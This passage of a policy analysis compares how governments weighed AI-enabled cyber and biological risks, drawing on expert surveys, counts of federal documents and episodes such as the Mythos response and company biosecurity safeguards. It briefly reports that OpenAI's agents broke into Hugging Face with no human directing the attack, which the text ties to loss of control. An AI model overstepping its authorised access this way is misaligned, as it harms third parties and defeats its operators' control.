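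By a rough calculation, each of the 200 successful attacks in the small-firm scenario would have to cost $500 million to match Righetti's $100 billion a year, but these firms take in only $10 million to $50 million a year. Even if AI made successful attacks ten times as common, each would have to cost $50 million, the top of that range. This kind of ransomware is therefore very unlikely to rival the biological risk as Righetti estimates it.

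The harm AI adds across all cybercrime might match the biological risk. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true figure is $300 billion, AI would have to raise it by only a third to add $100 billion, which would match the risk implied by Righetti's figure for the share of people who would try to start an epidemic. If the true share is a tenth of his figure, an increase of about 3% would be enough. If it is ten times his figure, cybercrime would have to more than quadruple. An analyst could therefore rank either risk first without making an obviously unreasonable assumption.

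Converting deaths into dollars adds another judgement. Righetti's $100 billion covers only the deaths and leaves out the harm a pandemic would do by closing businesses and schools. Murray and colleagues count only economic harm, so their figure omits people who could die in an attack on a hospital or a water system. A government that cares most about preventing deaths would give biology more weight than these dollar figures do.

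### Three views of the danger

People who consider biology the greater danger are usually thinking of the worst cases. The studies of past epidemics that Righetti relies on mostly imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces this to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from events several times deadlier than COVID-19. However, the forecasters, especially the biology experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the history of natural ones suggests.

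Murray and colleagues think that damage from cyberattacks probably also varies enormously, with rare disasters making up much of the expected loss, and that their method may not capture this well. It is still easier to see how a biological attack could kill millions, because a virus can spread from person to person without further help from the attacker. To kill as many, a cyberattack would have to keep essential services down for a long time while engineers tried to restore them. There is therefore a strong case that the worst biological attacks would kill more people than the worst cyberattacks, but a weaker case that they would do more financial damage.

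The case for putting cyber first is about timing. Criminals and spies already use AI, and models can take over hardened test networks that have no active defenders, whereas Righetti's AI scenario depends on an improvement in novices' laboratory work that nobody has yet demonstrated. A government could accept this and still believe that biology will eventually be worse. But some biological precautions have to be in place before an attack. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that stronger safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza. If they are right, a government that waited for proof of the danger would be without most of that protection when it was first needed.

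Sceptics think people exaggerate both dangers relative to ordinary attacks. Olvera argued that a bomb or a gun suits almost any attacker better than a virus, and the record supports her. Righetti cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. He says agents that don't spread would kill more than 1,000 people a year only if at least ten attacks a year each killed over 100, which he considers unlikely. In cyber, most steps in the Binance theft needed no AI, and criminals were doing enormous damage before they had capable models.

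This argument is good for common attacks but weak for epidemics. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.15%, as Righetti estimates for a world without much help from AI, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be 93%. At ten times that rate, it would still be 47%. The historical record therefore fits both the sceptics' view and a much more worrying one.

### Do experts follow the headlines too?

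Experts learn about danger partly from the same incidents and test results that attract politicians' attention. If these shape experts' estimates, comparing the estimates with policy attention is partly circular. The two could match simply because experts and politicians reacted to the same news.

Murray and colleagues' model is especially open to this objection. Murray and colleagues favoured types of attack that had been common in the past and took their starting figures from news reports, government agencies and security companies, so a rare or hidden kind of attack would have had little chance of entering the model. They measured AI's contribution with hacking tests, even for steps such as deceiving employees, for which they had no suitable test.

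Visible events may have influenced the Delphi study as well. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks ranked higher among the experts' main concerns than in the severity ratings because they were more salient to people outside the relevant field. They also note that past cybercrime gives experts a basis for estimating probability, which many other risks lack.

But experts don't base their estimates only on past incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly chance of a kind of epidemic that no terrorist has ever caused at 0.3%, and raised that estimate fivefold based on a test score. If they had judged only by known attacks, their estimates would probably have been much lower. But social influences may also have shaped their concern. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes how a flurry of media stories about AI and biology led to policy attention, with company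 and think-tank leaders often featured in the stories. Biosecurity specialists read those stories too, and many chose their careers because they already thought the danger was serious.

An expert who raises her estimate of cyber risk after a model takes over a test network is responding to real evidence. But if she leaves her estimate for biology unchanged because nobody could run an equally convincing test, her ranking of the two risks will partly reflect which field is easier to test.

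The expert estimates in all four studies were collected before April 2026, so neither the Mythos announcement nor the attention that followed can have influenced them. They also don't reflect AI's rapid improvement at hacking during 2026, and they can't show whether experts changed their minds as much as policymakers did.

In a better survey, the same people would answer separate questions about cyber and biology, with the same time period and the same thresholds for deaths and financial losses. They would answer both before and after a major public event. Some of them would be officials who already knew the facts behind the event, because any change in their answers would probably be due to publicity.

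## What the policy record shows: counts of attention and the reasons given for decisions

The largest count of US federal AI policy puts cyberattacks and weapons in one category, as the Delphi survey did, so it can't show whether cyber gets more attention than biology. Individual decisions are more informative. In 2023 and 2025, governments and companies acted on biology although nobody had seen an AI-assisted biological attack. In 2026, cyber got the faster response, but officials also had new evidence of danger, a defensive use for the technology, and an office ready to take charge.

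### Counting federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, including proposed bills, enacted laws and executive orders, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It used scores that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had assigned for an MIT project, rating how well each document covered 24 risks. "Minimal" coverage meant no more than a few sentences, and "good" coverage usually meant at least a paragraph describing specific measures.

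| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those mentions with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems, and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3% | 5% |

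The study used the same 24 risk categories as the Delphi survey, and two of them again combine hacking with weapons. The total of 112 documents that mention cyberattacks or weapons therefore doesn't show how many concern each. The top row covers attacks on AI systems rather than the use of AI to attack other things, so it isn't evidence of great interest in AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The study also stops 11 weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it misses the rise in attention that followed. It counts a minor bill the same as a major executive order and leaves out most laws that don't mention AI, such as general laws against hacking. The MIT project had compared AI models with expert reviewers on only six documents, a small check for a collection of this size. An appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories. This is probably a printing error, but if the same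 swap affected the scoring, the count for cyberattacks and weapons would be 160 instead of 112.

Federal documents don't simply follow expert concern. Saeri and colleagues report that 23.5% of experts in the Delphi survey chose power centralisation as one of their three main worries, while 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks. Yet the documents mention weapons and cyberattacks more than five times as often as power centralisation. Hung and colleagues observe that risks already established in regulation, such as privacy breaches and system security flaws, tend to get more coverage. This gives some support to the political-fit explanation, although it can't show that fit favours cyber over biology.

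### Hearings, news and polls

Counts of other kinds of attention have similar problems. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 13% of the US state committee reports it examined mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of a sample of research papers, mostly on how people interact with computers. Both figures use the same merged category. The 13% suggests that state committees paid little attention to either danger, perhaps because they considered both a federal responsibility.

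*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) counted news stories by broad type of risk, with all malicious use in one group. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use more than any other type, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on social, economic and environmental harm. Kahan and Slovic's work on values would predict this difference, since the outlets had access to the same events.

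Some polls ask about cyber alone. In Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 85% of 1,509 US adults polled in July and August 2025 said they were at least somewhat concerned. Most Americans were therefore already worried about AI hacking eight months before Mythos. The poll has no matching figure for biological weapons, so it doesn't show that Americans worried more about hacking.

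The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security specialists about both fields. In its *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 93% of respondents favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would do so within two to three years. The first figure measures support for a policy and the second measures belief about a risk, so the gap between them does not show that specialists worry more about cyber. A respondent could believe that AI makes bioweapons more likely and still oppose mandatory rules.

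In the survey, 25 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also answered more detailed questions, and 64% of them were concerned about the dual use of biology. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 45% and 80%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the project and was a partner in it. So advocates help produce the evidence about how much people care, though this doesn't invalidate the answers.

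Scoring the federal documents again with cyber and biology separated, and adding documents from after April 2026, could settle how much policy attention each field gets. Until then, the reasons people gave for particular decisions are better evidence than the counts.

### The October 2023 order: biology without an attack

Biology was prominent in AI policy from the start, even though visible misuse alone would have given it almost no place there in 2023. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). None of the hearings had cyber or biology in its title. But at the July 2023 hearing on principles for regulation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within two to three years AI might allow many more people to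 carry out large-scale biological attacks. He based the warning on six months of work with biosecurity experts who had tested the company's models.

Three months later, President Biden's executive order named biological threats as a focus for testing AI models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that the order also set a lower computing threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, so the reporting rules applied to much smaller models in biology than in other fields.

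In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an official from the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction later said the government was acting so soon because AI was at an early stage, so it could "catch this wave earlier", and because developers wanted to cooperate. The official also said that physically making such a weapon "remains hard", and saw this as an opportunity because each difficult step gave the government another chance to stop an attacker. Sceptics often give the same difficulty as a reason to wait.

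This episode is evidence that visible misuse isn't necessary for policy attention. Advocacy explains the attention better, since company leaders and biosecurity specialists had warned of the risk before there were any incidents. The official's reasoning suggests that it also helped that action was easy. But visibility in a broader sense may have mattered too, because legislators had recently seen during COVID-19 what an epidemic could do.

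### Britain renames its institute

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

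No cyberattack or biological incident prompted the change. It came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented it as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The most natural explanation is therefore that the word "security" suited a government that wanted to promote AI without appearing to ignore its dangers.

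The renaming is sometimes useful evidence that AI policy moved toward national security, but it is poor evidence of a move from biology to cyber, because the announcement mentioned both fields and the institute had been testing models in both since 2023.

### Companies add biological safeguards in 2025

AI companies know more about their models than outsiders do, so their decisions help test whether better-informed people prioritize different risks. Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution based on their own tests, not in response to any known attack.

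Anthropic's package, called ASL-3, combined tighter internal security to prevent theft of the model with restrictions on its use. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that the restrictions specifically targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report also described the evidence on biological risk as "limited and contested", so the companies were acting on a possibility that specialists still disputed.

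eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports that Anthropic had also written to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025, after tests showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with aspects of bioweapons development. The letter urged immediate action on AI security.

The safeguards can be explained without a visible incident. The companies judged relative danger from private tests, and those judgments explain the safeguards well. It also helped that a company can put a filter on its own model without asking anyone's permission. The companies may also have had less noble motives, such as fear of being blamed for an attack.

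The Trump administration also kept biology in its plans. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 included screening orders for synthetic DNA and having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test leading models for national security risks. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that CAISI was to work with agencies that had expertise in biological risks, and that an earlier national security memorandum on AI had a similar provision. Trump therefore kept part of his predecessor's approach to biology while cancelling other AI rules.

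### Mythos, an executive order and a 90-minute deadline

The US government responded to Mythos within weeks. In May 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described a plan to use the model to find and repair flaws in government systems, with the national cyber director in charge. Kratsios called the model an opportunity to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world", according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026).

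On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the administration had briefly considered requiring licences for the most powerful models, and that the order came nearly two weeks late. CSIS concluded that officials felt they had to show some action but had little desire to regulate the industry.

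A guest on the podcast Law Disrupted, who had taken part in the discussions, described the administration's thinking the same way. He said officials believed the best way to handle new risks was more technology and less red tape. He also said Anthropic had come to the administration and explained that it had a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Anthropic released Fable to the public two months after the Mythos announcement, and the government treated it much more severely. Officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and use its underlying hacking abilities. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing it worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it.

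The rival explanations could each explain part of this episode. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was highly visible, but officials also learned about the model directly from the company, and some agencies had early access to it, so they could judge its abilities without relying on news coverage. This makes relative danger a more credible explanation, though nobody knows whether officials would have acted as fast if Anthropic had told them about Mythos but the public had never heard of it.

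The Fable restriction is better evidence for the danger explanation than the June order is, because SecureBio's account describes a private concern about safeguards and no public attack. But its form, a ban on foreign users, also fits the ease-of-action explanation, because the Commerce Department already controls what foreigners may obtain from American technology companies. Politics may also have made officials quicker to impose the ban. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company objected to unrestricted military use of its AI, though there is no direct evidence that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department.

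The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, continued to favour cooperation over rules. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* described an approach without new regulations. In September, Cairncross said that AI had revealed long-standing problems in cybersecurity rather than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In October, he warned against government overregulation and called for closer work with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

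Cairncross's view makes cyber risk unusually comfortable for this administration to address. If the problem is old, badly maintained software, the remedy is to repair it, preferably with American AI. He therefore didn't need to argue for building less capable models.

### What the science adviser said about biology

According to the Milken Institute's transcript, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that debate over the previous month had been "very focused on the cyber risk, which obviously is here now". He added that future models might be very good at things related to biological or nuclear threats, so the government needed the capacity to test for all of them. He was contrasting a present danger with possible later ones, and he ranked biology no higher than nuclear weapons. This is a narrower claim than the view people have reported, that he considers cyber and biology the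 two main risks from AI.

The stronger version comes from a talk he gave at Startup School 2026, an event run by the investment company Y Combinator. A post by Y Combinator (2026) confirms the talk and lists a segment called "Which AI Risks Are Overblown?", but doesn't include his answer. According to Summify's *Michael Kratsios*, a machine-written summary, he named cyber and biology as his two main concerns and called the alarm about biology in 2021 and 2022 somewhat overblown.

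*The White House's Real AI Fears*, published by the software company MindStudio, adds his supposed reason, that people had been warning about AI-enabled bioweapons for years and no incident had occurred. Both accounts are paraphrases, and only MindStudio's includes the reason, so neither deserves as much weight as his words in May.

If MindStudio is right, this is the closest any official in the six episodes came to confirming the visibility explanation. Kratsios would have been treating the lack of a known incident as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger, although a few years without an incident are weak evidence when disasters are rare.

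His argument would be stronger against anyone who predicted that an attack would have happened by now, since that prediction failed. Both summaries report that he still wanted the government to build the means to test models for biological risk. So even on the least favourable reading, he ranked biology second but did not dismiss it.

### California goes to court

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

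This is the only one of the six episodes that began with a known victim, and visibility clearly helped. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and METR had published a long account of what the agents did. Much of the evidence a prosecutor or attorney general might want was already public four months before the suit.

A court case also depends on having a remedy. When there is an injured party and an identifiable defendant, a state can seek one under existing law without waiting for new legislation. Nobody has identified a victim of AI-assisted biological misuse, so a state equally worried about biology would have had no comparable case to bring. Cyber cases are easier to bring partly because the harm is visible and partly because it has happened at all. The suit therefore doesn't show that California considers cyber the greater danger.

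Because the case involved no human attacker, a state could also cite it as a reason to worry about losing control of AI, which is a different problem from criminals using AI.

### Biology gets its own disclosure

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published its five biology cases, which gave biology a public event of its own. If visibility were the main driver of policy attention, biology should have become a higher policy priority soon afterward.

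AI's security risks did draw public comment. Tom Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needed to know the government was reviewing the most powerful models for major national security risks. Bettelheim and Owens also reported growing calls for official safety standards to replace voluntary consultations, possibly with CAISI in charge. On 24 September, the day President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) urged the two presidents to start work on AI and bioweapons.

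Paxton gave reasons beyond the cases in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. He argued that a country's intentions are hard to read from its biological research, and that rivals usually assume the worst about each other. If China sees the United States trying to keep it away from a technology that Americans describe as a threat to humanity, it may conclude that the United States is also becoming more interested in bioweapons. Ambiguous evidence could therefore encourage an arms race even if neither side wanted one. Anyone who publicises biological misuse should consider this risk, since more visibility could make both governments more suspicious without making either better informed.

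Paxton also mentions a Google report about one user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon, so Anthropic's five cases are not the only ones an AI company has made public.

More formal responses followed in the next few weeks. Amodei asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. On 6 October, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls on companies to strengthen their internal controls on risks including biosecurity. Raj Panjabi (2026) points out in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the accord is voluntary and lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He adds that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening, which could have imposed binding duties, had not advanced since January.

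Interest in biology was already growing before the disclosure, so the disclosure does not explain all this attention. RAND published nine proposed measures against AI-enabled biological attacks in August. A week before the disclosure, Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reported a specialist's warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* summarised the same Financial Times reporting, which found a growing belief among AI executives and biosecurity experts that biology might be the next field to secure after cyber. In the week of the disclosure, Anthropic insiders also warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, which attracted a great deal of coverage.

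So the disclosure is only a modest test of the visibility explanation, and biology did only moderately well on it. The event was visible, but it had no victims, and Anthropic said the cases weren't evidence of an imminent biological threat. An official who read the report carefully would have had more reason to ask for better monitoring than to demand emergency action.

### Weighing the explanations

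In March 2025, Anthropic told the Trump White House that its models were getting better at helping with bioweapons. In 2026, it told the same administration that it had a model with advanced hacking abilities, and this warning led to a much faster response. Advocacy can't easily explain the difference, because both warnings came from the same company.

The two cases differed partly in their evidence. Companies could run Mythos on their own software and see the flaws it found, and Kratsios mentioned their public reports of doing so. Nobody could check the biological warning that way. But Mythos was also a far more capable model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so we can't tell from this comparison whether officials cared about the danger itself or about how easily they could see it. A cleaner test would need a biological result as convincing as Mythos that officials ignored, and none exists.

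Real gains in capability justify much of the response to cyber. But they don't fully explain why officials chose cyber over biology, because the reasons officials gave for acting on cyber didn't include a comparison of expected harm. Kratsios's reason was timing, which is a sensible reason to deal with cyber first but is little help in judging which risk could eventually do more damage.

Cyber had a further advantage because the model that could break into government systems could also help repair them, so officials could respond by using more AI. The trade-off is less attractive in biology. AI can speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but these take time to develop, test and distribute, and some proposed safeguards would restrict data that scientists now share freely. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests a system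 of tiers that would give legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive data. Even that would mean new controls on research, which an administration opposed to red tape might not welcome.

Proposals for biology exist, so a lack of them can't be what held policy back. RAND's nine measures cover access to information and materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, includes an appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. The more likely obstacle is that many biological remedies need Congress or many private suppliers to agree, whereas the White House could ask its own cyber director to begin repairing software immediately.

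Cyber also has established supporters in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which two senators ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and growing cybersecurity threats. One of them, Mike Rounds, chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, so he would have had a reason to take up the subject even if Mythos had received much less publicity.

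Advocacy explains why biology has stayed on the agenda better than it explains why cyber overtook it. Biosecurity specialists have kept warning since 2023, and they now have famous allies. Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reports that Bill Gates said AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and cyber early in 2026, and called it "insane" to let the industry regulate itself. Guerra disagreed about biology, saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

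Panjabi thinks both sides are missing the more practical question of what the government should do when someone crosses a threshold. In 2023 the national security adviser asked him whether to alert President Biden after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. He advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger for action. He now wants similar triggers for AI. For example, he thinks the government should require independent testing of models before release if someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that previously required an expert.

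Agreed triggers would make policy depend less on which risk produces the most striking news. But somebody would still have to notice the trigger, and Panjabi's example could happen in a private laboratory with no outsiders present. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI threat fusion center", which would combine information from different sources. It might help officials see more of what companies and intelligence agencies already know, but it couldn't collect evidence that nobody has.

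### Did cyber push biology aside?

Policymakers mostly added cyber to an agenda that already included biology. The Biden order, Britain's renamed institute and Trump's AI Action Plan all dealt with biology before Mythos appeared. Afterwards, Kratsios still wanted to test models for biological threats, and the October accord still included biosecurity. Mythos also helped biosecurity specialists make their case by giving them a well-known example of the kind of surprise they feared.

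The answer could be different for biology's *share* of attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee spends 10 of its 50 hours of AI hearings on biology one year and 12 of 100 hours the next. Biology gets more time, but its share falls from 20% to 12%. People could then disagree about whether cyber displaced biology and both be right, because one side is counting share and the other is counting hours.

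The stalled Senate bill is the best candidate for a case of cyber displacing biology, but the timing doesn't fit well. According to Panjabi, the bill had not moved since January, about three months before the Mythos announcement, so attention to cyber can't have caused the initial delay, though it might have prolonged it by taking up legislators' time. Policy clearly moved faster on cyber, which got an executive order and a programme of repairs within two months, while biology's supporters were still waiting for binding rules.

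| Episode | Visibility | Relative danger | Political fit and ease of action | Expert advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Weak: no AI-assisted attack had occurred, though COVID-19 was a recent memory | Some: specialists gave warnings based on early tests | Some: officials saw several points at which to stop an attacker | Strong: warnings came before any incident |
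| UK institute renamed, February 2025 | Weak: no incident prompted it | Weak: the institute already worked on both risks | Strong: "security" suited the government's aims | Weak: no campaign was needed to explain it |
| Company safeguards for biology, 2025 | Weak: companies acted on their own tests | Strong: they could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Some: companies control their own models | Some: companies were also warning governments |
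| Mythos and the Fable restriction, 2026 | Strong for Mythos; weaker for Fable | Strong: officials had direct access to new evidence | Strong: repairs and limits on foreign users were familiar tools | Some: Anthropic approached the administration |
| California's suit, November 2026 | Strong: the attack had a known victim and a public record | Some: the attack revealed a real failure of control | Strong: the state could go to court | Unclear |
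| Reactions to the biology disclosure, from September 2026 | Some: discussion increased, but had begun earlier | Weak: the cases did not establish harmful intent | Strong as a reason for the lack of binding action | Strong: specialists had proposals ready |
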